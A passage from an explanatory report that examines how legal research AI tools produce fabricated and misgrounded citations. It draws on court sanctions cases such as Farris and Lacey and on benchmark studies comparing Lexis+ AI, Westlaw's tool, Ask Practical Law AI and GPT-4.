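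In a larger change, both companies started selling separate checks in 2026. In May, LexisNexis (2026) introduced Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, which flag citations in a draft that the company cannot match to its own collection. LexisNexis described them as confirming that a cited authority "exists and is retrievable", which covers premises 2 and 4. LawSites (2026) immediately pointed out that the feature apparently could not check whether a case supports the statement it is cited for.

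By the end of October, LexisNexis had extended the claim to premises 5 and 6. In a company announcement published as Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026), it wrote that Shepard's Verify helps lawyers assess a citation's status, its quotations, and "whether cited authority supports the proposition for which it is used". In November, the company's chief AI officer went further in WebWire's *Legal AI in 2027*, writing that lawyers need not only good law but also the particular holding that fits their client's facts. Meeting that need depends on the search as well as the reading.

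Thomson Reuters (2026) moved in the same direction in August by releasing Deep Research Verify, which "checks whether cited Westlaw and Practical Law authority supports specific legal assertions". This directly addresses premise 5. Checking for support is a more useful promise than "hallucination-free", but it is much harder to keep because the software has to judge what an opinion means. The announcement includes no figure for how often those judgments are right.

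## How an answer built on real sources can still be wrong

A legal research tool can find a real case, link to it and still misstate the law. In the first half of 2024, Magesh and colleagues collected examples from three products: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. These products keep changing, so the examples are better evidence of how retrieval fails than of what a current tool would answer. Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, but not the passages it had given the model, so outsiders can only partly trace the cause of an error.

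### Search

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 order by a Judge Brinkema of a federal trial court in Virginia. It also wrote that the plaintiff had appealed "Judge Ellis's decision", which suggests yet another author. The order wasn't notable either, since it had been cited only once outside the same litigation.

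The likely cause is how embeddings measure similarity. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words, so its embedding was probably close to that of a question about a Judge Luther. An embedding represents a text as a whole and doesn't record the author separately. A search for "Wilgarten" in a database's judge-name field would presumably have returned nothing.

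Legal terms that sound alike cause the same trouble. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

A research tool can retrieve the wrong material when a question doesn't state which area of law it concerns. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, which a law student would have recognized before looking anything up. Ask Practical Law AI instead retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, which matched only the question's wording.

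### Selection

A text on the right subject can still be the wrong legal authority for the question. Asked about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the model had received a passage that left out the context or had failed to use the context it was given.

Another question was what workers in the Eleventh Circuit must prove when they claim that an employer punished them for taking medical leave. Lexis+ AI answered that the circuit had not settled this. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen*, the circuit's latest controlling decision, for one view and two trial court rulings from 2019 and 2020 for another. All three cases were real and relevant, but trial courts in the circuit have to follow *Lapham*, so their older rulings don't leave the question open.

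Overruled decisions are a particular problem, because later opinions keep describing them. The *Casey* error described earlier, in which Lexis+ AI applied an overruled abortion test by citing a case that merely described it, is one example. In another, Lexis+ AI wrote that police may search parts of a car for a driver's identification documents, and presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision that had allowed this, as current law. For support it cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

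The system had therefore found the best possible source on the question. A court that overrules a decision usually has to explain the old decision first, and a passage from that explanation in *Lopez* could read like current law. Filtering out overruled cases would not have prevented this error, since *Lopez* is good law.

Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents the model received. An accurate summary of an overruled or foreign decision meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter legal standard, which also requires the sources to govern the question.

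### Reading

A model can state the opposite of a court's ruling even when it has the right passage. *Robers v. United States* concerned a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud. The law reduced the amount he owed the banks by the value of "any part of the property" returned to them, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this included the houses that served as collateral for the loans. It held that the property was the money the banks had lost, not the houses. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* as holding that receiving the collateral counts as returning the loan money.

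Four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail state the opposite of what the court held. In at least two of the four, the tool's statement matches the trial court's decision, which the higher court reversed. Appeals court opinions typically describe the ruling under review and each side's arguments before reaching a conclusion, so much of the text in a sound opinion describes positions that the judges reject.

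The tools also attributed parties' statements and arguments to the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* was a lawsuit against the company behind the online world *Second Life*. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court had recognized participants' "full intellectual property protection" in what they created there, but the opinion was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant. In another answer, the same tool wrote that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing statute unconstitutional, when a defendant had argued this and lost.

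Ask Practical Law AI draws on guides that lawyers have already written in plain terms, which should make reading easier. But when asked about the undue burden test, it gave the old *Casey* rule and cited three articles, all of which discuss the end of that rule. One of them mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The tool also said that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, and cited an article stating that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on their having guns. (The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, which made the answer roughly right, though the cited article still contradicted it.)

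### Writing

The model can also add something that no source contains. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. It wrote that this paragraph makes certain deadlines for creditors who want a debt to survive the bankruptcy "jurisdictional", meaning that a court must enforce them even if nobody objects. The claim about the deadlines is probably wrong too, because in 2004 the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional.

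Magesh and colleagues classify this as a fabrication, but they think it came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the system had retrieved. If so, the model took one judge's view, which was probably no longer valid, and presented it as the text of a national rule. Another Westlaw answer, which is harder to explain, said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a U.S. Supreme Court decision. A state court can't do that, and the Nebraska opinion doesn't mention that decision.

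Even when a lawyer's research is sound, a model can introduce false citations if it rewrites the text afterward. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) quotes a lawyer's declaration from *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe International*. The lawyer had found real authorities on Westlaw, put some of them into a brief, and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix its grammar and badly phrased sentences. The filed brief contained invented citations.

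A safeguard at this stage can make an error harder to find. Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, puts a red flag on any case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool never cited red-flagged cases in the answers they graded, though it sometimes repeated statements from them. They suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any red-flagged cases.

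For example, the tool answered a question about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a request for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for money. It stated the rule correctly, with a citation, and then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a 2003 Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

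If their suspicion is right, the software detected the bad source, then removed the citation but kept the statement. A lawyer who saw the citation with its red flag would probably have stopped to check. Deleting the sentence along with the citation, or showing both with a warning, would be safer.

Magesh and colleagues also estimated how often different causes contributed to each product's false answers.

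| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Cited authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A wrong answer can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. The figures don't show which product made the most errors. They do suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, and that Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

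### *United States v. Farris*

The best-documented court case about a legal research product is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky, and the trial judge increased his sentencing range because he had played a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer appealed the increase.

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026), the file's metadata also listed "CoCounsel" as the author. CoCounsel is the Thomson Reuters assistant whose original developer had promised that it "does not make up facts".

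The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited:

- The brief quoted the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines as stating that "mere presence or knowledge of the offense" does not make someone a participant.
- It quoted *United States v. Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough for an increase, and said that the court had reversed one on similar facts. The court had upheld it.
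- It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The court did set aside an increase in *Anthony*, but because of how the trial court had counted participants, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

All three sources are real. The judges searched other relevant authorities for similar wording and found none, so they doubted the lawyer had just mixed up his citations. They ordered him to explain who had written the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked the citations.

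He admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He had then worked on that draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief in the same way. He said he was unfamiliar with the program, which his office had acquired in August 2025. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not checked the draft adequately.

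The opinion doesn't explain how the tool came to write the false quotations. It doesn't give the staff member's instructions or say whether CoCounsel searched for case law or worked only from the uploaded documents and its training. It is also unknown whether the model had the text of *Washington* or *Anthony*, or whether the draft came with links or warnings. The false quotations do show that something went wrong in the writing, because a bad search could have returned the wrong case but would not have invented quotations. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists Thomson Reuters as an alleged developer of the system involved, but that listing doesn't explain the failure.

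The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer. Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, they warned that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal technology company. They removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, although they acknowledged his candor and his 40-year career without discipline. They also referred the matter to the circuit's chief judge for possible disciplinary proceedings and sent copies of the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

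### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Blame is harder to assign in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance dispute in which two law firms filed a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. Two of the cited cases, *Booth v. Allstate* and *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were false.

A partner at the law firm Ellis George had prepared an outline with AI and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them how he had made it. They used his citations in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked them. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to resolve disputes over evidence, told the lawyers that he could not find *Booth* or one of the quotations. They replaced those two within hours and filed the brief again with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner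 struck the briefs, denied the requests for evidence that the briefs supported, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

The partner swore that he believed he had used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, and that he had also briefly searched the internet with Google's Gemini. He could not say whether one of the tools had returned false information or whether he had copied something incorrectly.

The invented cases may not have come from Gemini, even though it was the only general-purpose tool of the three. The partner had used it to look for cases on insurers defending against bad-faith claims, the subject of the invented *Booth* quotation, but the whole lawsuit was about bad faith, so he had probably asked the other tools about it too. Legal products have also been suspected of inventing cases. Magesh and colleagues mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, and Charlotin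 lists Lexis+ AI as the tool used in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a California case with one fabricated and two misrepresented authorities.

A copying error could explain a wrong page number, but hardly a complete invented quotation. The lawyers did make copying errors. Three of them submitted sworn corrections that all cite a New York decision as 137 A.2d 401, when the series is A.D.2d. *Lacey* shows that access to legal research tools doesn't prevent invented citations, but it doesn't prove that any particular tool failed.

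### Invented cases inside the databases

The tools in these examples searched mostly genuine texts. A genuine text can also repeat an invented citation. The most famous example is the *Mata* opinion. Castel named the fake cases and attached the text of the invented *Varghese* decision, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded the whole text as part of his opinion and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases.

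Within a few days both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text of the fake decision with an image. People can still read the decision as part of the court's record, but a text search no longer finds its words. This matters for retrieval systems because software that splits an opinion into passages could separate a fake case from the judge's warning about it.

Westlaw and Lexis now mark decisions that mention invented or misrepresented authorities. Westlaw usually adds a notice within a day or two, stating that the document discusses "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", that the citations are not attributable to the court, and that links are unavailable. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new notice with a pink triangle and planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and read what is wrong with it. As of June 5, Westlaw had warnings on 797 decisions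 and Lexis on 889.

Removing links is difficult because many invented citations use the volume and page number of a real decision. Both databases have occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case on that page, which makes the citation look genuine. Lexis's new system is supposed to prevent this.

The notices also depend on someone having spotted the problem. They work well for a decision that punishes a lawyer for fake citations, because the judge has already identified them. But an opinion whose author relied on fake citations looks like any other until someone complains.

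A real court opinion can itself contain false citations, as did the one that Judge Julien Neals withdrew in July 2025. Charlotin's entry for it lists one fabricated case, four false quotations from cases and two misrepresented cases. Lawyers in a separate lawsuit had already cited the opinion as persuasive authority, according to Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations*. Another judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, replaced a faulty order, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it remained on the public docket because the state's attorney general had attached a copy to a filing. She wanted him to explain what had gone wrong, but a search tool that covers court filings could still retrieve the faulty text.

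There is little sign so far that invented cases are spreading from one published opinion to another. UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in *Fletcher*, which used it as a warning. By then other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times. But *Varghese* is the best-known fake case, and lawyers are much less likely to recognize an obscure one. The publishers' notices may also be missing from copies of the opinions elsewhere on the web, where general chatbots search.

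### Which kind of error is worse

Magesh and colleagues argue that misgrounded citations are "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright" because they are harder to spot. A link can also make the answer look more reliable than it is.

Vendors see links to sources as the solution. Steptoe reports that Thomson Reuters is marketing its rebuilt CoCounsel with the promise that lawyers can trace every citation to a linked source and read it. Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote in August that its goal was not "autonomous brief generation", and that professionals need to see the work behind a result before they vouch for it. On this view, a misgrounded citation is easier to deal with than an invented one, because a lawyer can open the linked source and see that it doesn't support the claim.

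How well this works depends on the error.

| Error | What a reader finds by following the citation |
|---|---|
| Holding reversed in *Robers* | The correct holding, three pages after the start |
| Linden's promise attributed to the court in *Bragg* | A sentence that names Linden as the one making the announcement |
| *Arturo D.* treated as current law | A decision that overrules it |
| *Casey* test taken from a later case | An accurate description of the old test, in a case that no court has overturned |
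| Overruled Missouri exception | No citation to follow |

A careful reader who opens the source would catch the first three errors quickly. Catching the *Casey* error requires knowing about a decision that isn't on the page, and catching the Missouri error requires a new search. A link straight to a highlighted passage might even make some errors more convincing, if the passage describes a ruling that the court goes on to reverse.

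Links also save less time than they seem to. Suppose looking up a case takes two minutes and reading the relevant parts takes fifteen. For a brief with 20 citations, that is 40 minutes of looking up cases and five hours of reading. Links could eliminate most of the 40 minutes but would not shorten the reading.

In *Lacey*, Wilner looked up several of the cited cases because the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He identified one of the two nonexistent cases and one of the six real cases that the lawyers later conceded they had misquoted. He learned about the rest only after ordering the lawyers to check every citation. The numbers are too small to prove much, but he missed a larger share of the misquoted cases than of the nonexistent ones.

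Misgrounded citations can also do more lasting damage than invented ones if a judge relies on them. The next person who looks for an invented case will probably discover that it doesn't exist, but if a ruling misstates a real case, later lawyers can truthfully cite that ruling for the mistaken rule, because a court did adopt it.

Magesh and colleagues are therefore right about any error that reaches a lawyer who checks only whether cases exist. A linked source does help a lawyer who will read it, as the vendors say, and even an overruled case can be a useful place to start research. But a trusted brand can discourage checking. In 2026, in a different lawsuit involving State Farm, a lawyer filed seven nonexistent citations after using a tool called Irys. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that she wrongly believed the tool was connected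 to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

A link may lead to a page that people without lawyers can't open. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that many American opinions are available only behind the paywalls of Westlaw or Lexis, and some aren't available even there. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction and most court opinions, so a court can reasonably expect even someone without a lawyer to look up a case before citing it.

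## Do research tools with retrieval make fewer errors?

Examples of errors show how a research tool can fail, but not how often it does, or whether a chatbot without a legal database would have done better. Answering those questions requires giving both the same queries and grading the answers. Magesh and colleagues did this in the spring of 2024, in the study that supplied most of the product errors described so far, and published the final version in a law journal in 2025.

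### How the 2024 test worked

The test had 202 questions in four groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors of fair use in copyright law? |
| Law that depends on place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premises | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels? |
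| Facts about a case | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

Twenty of the questions came word for word from a bar exam course, and another 20 came from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for AI. Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted the rest. They publicly registered the full list on March 22, 2024, when they had tried only one of the questions on any tool, so they couldn't pick questions they already knew a product would get wrong. They pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without retrieval and told it to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary".

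People graded all the answers by hand. They first decided whether an answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect, even if the statement didn't matter to the question. If the answer was correct, they checked whether its sources supported the key statements. Each answer ended up in one of three categories:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct, and suitable sources support its key statements.
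- **Hallucinated:** the answer is incorrect, or it is correct but misgrounded.
- **Incomplete:** the tool declined to answer, gave irrelevant information, or gave a correct answer without sources for its key statements.

For false-premise questions, a reply that the tool could find no such case counted as correct.

To test the grading, a fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original category for 41 of them. Two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

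κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 if graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which is good for such a difficult task. But a second grader put about one answer in seven in a different category, so a gap of three or four points between two products would mean little.

### What the 2024 products scored

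| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

(These percentages follow from the counts in the article's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures in a few places.)

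Lexis+ AI did clearly better than GPT-4. It hallucinated less than half as often and gave accurate answers to 33 more questions.

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Ask Practical Law AI's count was low mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. It gave 40 accurate answers, against 131 from Lexis+ AI. Its collection of practice guides often didn't cover the question. The low rate still has some value, because a refusal does a lawyer much less harm than a false answer. But its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded almost as often as GPT-4's.

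Westlaw's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that retrieval prevents false answers. Its tool hallucinated on 66 questions, compared with 87 for GPT-4, but it also gave fewer accurate answers, 85 compared with 98. It hallucinated less often mostly because it left more answers incomplete.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers have more chances to fail, because one false statement is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, its share of hallucinated answers would have been about 1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219), or 26 percent, which closes roughly half of the gap with Westlaw. The extra length may have been useful to a lawyer, but it earned no credit in the grading and made the answers slower to check.

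These figures describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis had released a second generation of Lexis+ AI before the first results came out, and Magesh and colleagues noticed the answers changing during testing.

### What "17% to 33%" measures

The article's abstract states that the three products "each hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time". This range is the share of answers that contained at least one error of any kind. It doesn't mean that 17 to 33 percent of the citations were bad, or that a third of the cases Westlaw's tool cited do not exist.

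The range of 17 to 33 percent counts answers, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per citation. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57 percent of its citations when drafting documents without sources. Comparing this with Westlaw's 33 percent doesn't show that a free chatbot is five times as reliable as an expensive research service. If each answer has n citations, bad citations occur independently, and a share R of answers contain at least one, then the share of bad citations is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). With five citations in each answer, 17 percent of answers would correspond to about 4 percent of citations, and 33 percent to about 8 percent.

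Even the converted figures would not be comparable, because Liu and colleagues counted only fabricated citations, while Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement, including statements with no citation. A tool could therefore have a 33 percent error rate on the second test without inventing any cases. For questions about a case's citation, Magesh and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if its year was off by one or it left out a required court name.

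The article doesn't give the number of cases, if any, that the products invented. The grading instructions include a label for an answer that cites a nonexistent source, but graders judged sources only if the answer was otherwise correct, so they marked a false answer that cited an invented case simply as incorrect. The public data can't fully settle the matter either, because Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of the dataset so that developers' models could not memorize it.

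The article describes 20 of the products' errors in detail, and none involves a nonexistent case. The closest is the nonexistent paragraph of a bankruptcy rule. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different failures, so they are not a random sample. Still, they fit the argument that searching a real database mainly prevents citations to sources that don't exist, and that most of the remaining errors are misgrounded or simply wrong answers.

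Comparisons with older tests of chatbots can also mislead. Stanford HAI, a Stanford research institute, introduced the 2024 results by citing an earlier study in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on at least 58 percent of legal queries. That figure was GPT-4's rate on questions about randomly chosen cases. On the 202 questions in the 2024 test, GPT-4 hallucinated 43 percent of the time without retrieval, so much of the apparent drop from 58 to 17 percent came from asking different questions.

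### Where a database helped

If retrieval makes the difference, it should help most with law that a model is unlikely to have learned well in training. The article's appendix reports results for 15 kinds of question, which allows a rough check. The table below compares two sets of these questions. The first covers well-established rules and issues that the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019. The second covers disagreements between appeals courts, recent changes in the law, and the local rules of particular trial courts.

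| | GPT-4, closed-book | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-known law (50 questions)** | | | | |
| Accurate | 37 | 38 | 26 | 24 |
| Hallucinated | 8 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| **Local, disputed or recent law (40 questions)** | | | | |
| Accurate | 12 | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| Hallucinated | 27 | 6 | 15 | 13 |

On questions about well-known law, GPT-4 did as well without a database as Lexis+ AI did with one. On the other set of questions, GPT-4 hallucinated on two-thirds and Lexis+ AI on 15 percent.

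Westlaw's tool shows the same pattern more strongly. It hallucinated less than GPT-4 on local, disputed and recent law, but almost three times as often on well-known law. On the 20 questions about well-established rules, it hallucinated on nine and GPT-4 on one. The tool apparently ran on GPT-4, so a similar model did worse on these questions with a legal database than without one. This may be because the model builds its answer from whatever passages the search returns, including descriptions of losing arguments and reversed decisions, even when it could have stated a familiar rule correctly from memory. The tool's longer answers probably contributed too.

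This comparison has some weaknesses. Nobody chose these two sets in advance, and Magesh and colleagues warn that the results for individual kinds of question are based on very few answers. The questions about well-known law all come from LegalBench, whose answers are public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. But the difference between the two sets is large for both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, and it is in the direction the theory predicts.

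Retrieval gave no advantage on the 22 questions with false premises. GPT-4 hallucinated on two of them, Lexis+ AI on four and Westlaw's tool on five. Two of the four errors by Lexis+ AI concerned Judge Wilgarten, the fictional judge, and GPT-4 answered both of those questions correctly. A search nearly always returns something, and having those results may make a model more likely to answer a question that it should reject.

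Retrieval had a clearer benefit for simple facts about cases. GPT-4 named the wrong author for nine of ten opinions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool never named a wrong author, but Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to seven of the ten questions and Westlaw's tool to nine, even though a database record would normally show who wrote an opinion.

### The dispute with Thomson Reuters

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't cover Westlaw's tool, which was then available only to law firms. Thomson Reuters had refused Magesh and colleagues' requests for access three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. After the first results came out, the company gave them access to Westlaw's tool, and they put the same questions to it between May 23 and May 27. They reported in the updated version that Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

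Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing had shown a lower rate and that it would welcome working with Stanford on benchmarks, according to a press report quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). LexisNexis disputed the findings too. LLRX also quotes the blog Legal AI World, which acknowledges that the study's method was imperfect at first but points out that the companies responded with unpublished data.

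Thomson Reuters's unpublished rate is hard to evaluate because it might be accurate but based on easier questions, a narrower definition of hallucination, or both. The rate in the 2024 test might also have been close to zero if only invented cases had counted.

A more substantial objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions weren't a random sample of what lawyers ask, and that only the companies know what such a sample would look like. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those, and because the companies made no exception for them in their promises. They said they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, not to estimate how often a typical lawyer would see one.

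A test made up of hard questions can refute the companies' advertising, which claimed no exceptions. But because the questions were hard, 33 percent is not a good estimate of the chance that a given Westlaw answer was wrong, even in 2024. The companies could have supplied a better estimate by publishing results on a random sample of their customers' questions, along with their definition of an error.

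### A trial with law students

These scores describe what a tool writes before anyone has checked it. A lawyer is supposed to correct the errors before a judge sees them, so it also matters how good the finished work is. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested this in a randomized trial. They assigned upper-level law students at random to carry out legal tasks in one of three ways:

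- with Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval from the company vLex
- with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons through a problem before it answers
- without any AI

The students in *AI-Powered Lawyering* completed six tasks, including drafting a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Both AI tools, Vincent AI and o1-preview, significantly improved the quality of their work, whereas earlier research on GPT-4 had mostly found that it made people faster without making their work better. In the published version, AI produced statistically significant productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. An earlier summary gave gains of 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview. The gains were large in both versions, though their exact size evidently depends on the analysis.

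The results on false statements favored retrieval. The work of students who used o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while students who used Vincent AI, the tool with retrieval, produced roughly as many as students without AI. Vincent AI gave students most of the benefit of AI without an obvious increase in errors. But o1-preview improved the depth of students' analysis, and Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

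"Roughly as many" is weaker than it sounds, because the trial was small. The preprint reported 127 students and a later account reported 137, which is about 45 per group at most if the groups were equal. If three of 42 students without AI and six of 42 with Vincent AI had handed in a false citation, the rate would have doubled, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The trial makes a very large increase in errors unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

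This trial has an advantage over the 2024 product test because it assigned tools at random, so more careful or experienced students could not choose Vincent AI for themselves. But Vincent AI and o1-preview are different products built on different models, so although the trial shows which tool left fewer errors in the students' work, it can't show how much of the difference came from retrieval. Lawyers may also check less carefully than students in an experiment when a filing is due that night, or more carefully because they could lose their licenses.

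### Legal products against a chatbot that searches

By 2025 the main alternative to a legal research tool was a chatbot that could search the web. In July of that year, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, and to three legal products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It later dropped one question because of a wording error. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied the questions and model answers. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

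At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score and the quality of the sources for 40 percent. The other 10 percent depended on whether the answer was clear and ready to share with a client or colleague.

| | Accuracy | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal products, average | 80% | 76% |
| ChatGPT with web search | 80% | 70% |
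| Lawyers without generative AI | 71% | Below all four AI products |

The legal products' better databases gave them better sources but did not make their answers more accurate. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five kinds of question. Its sources were better than theirs only for questions that required the latest information, where the open web has an advantage over a database that someone has to update.

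Graders could give partial credit, so the 20 points missing from an accuracy score of 80 percent include incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. The score can't be compared with the 65 percent for Lexis+ AI in the 2024 test, because the questions and the grading were different. Vals AI didn't report how many of the cited cases were invented or misgrounded.

The test also gave partial credit for some answers that strict grounding would rule out. For eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right documents, but it often answered from its own knowledge anyway. A lawyer might welcome such an answer if it came with a clear warning, but it would be an unsourced statement in a brief.

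The lawyers' score of 71 percent shows that people make mistakes too, and the 2024 test had no human group for comparison. But the lawyers had fewer answers with a score of zero than the AI products. They more often lost points for short answers that were correct but incomplete. They took about 23 minutes per question on average, according to LawNext.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those margins would put the AI products more than 20 points ahead overall, but the AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall and the lawyers scored 69 percent. At least one of the margins must be wrong or measure something else.

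The choice of products is a bigger problem. Companies had to agree to take part, and they could withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never entered. vLex entered Vincent AI, the product from the student trial, but withdrew it before the results appeared. It told LawNext that the benchmark wasn't designed for tools made for large organizations, which may be true. But the right to withdraw still makes the published scores look better than a full set would, because a company that expects a poor result has more reason to leave. Some participants were also customers of Vals AI, though blind grading limits how much that could have affected the scores.

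The questions were also easier to research than real ones in some respects. They specified where to look, for example in federal case law, so the tools didn't have to work out which jurisdiction mattered. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's was not lower. The test also didn't include finding authorities to support a given argument, the task that led to the invented citations in *Mata*.

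### How much of the difference is due to retrieval?

None of these studies compares the same model with and without retrieval. Each compares whole products, which differ in many other ways:

| Comparison | What differs besides retrieval |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI and closed-book GPT-4 | Possibly the model, the hidden instructions, the citation checks, and how readily the tool declines to answer |
| Westlaw's tool and closed-book GPT-4 | The instructions, the length of the answers, and how readily the tool declines to answer |
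| Vincent AI and o1-preview | The model, its method of reasoning, and the design of the product |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack or Midpage and ChatGPT | The model and the database; all four search for sources |

The results of the first two comparisons depend heavily on how willing each tool was to decline a question. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge, so that its answers would be comparable with those of tools that cite cases and make definite statements. This instruction probably pushed it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. It gave incomplete answers to only 8 percent of the questions, compared with 18 to 63 percent for the legal research products. If GPT-4 had been allowed to say "I don't know," it might have hallucinated on fewer than 43 percent of them, which would have reduced the advantage credited to retrieval.

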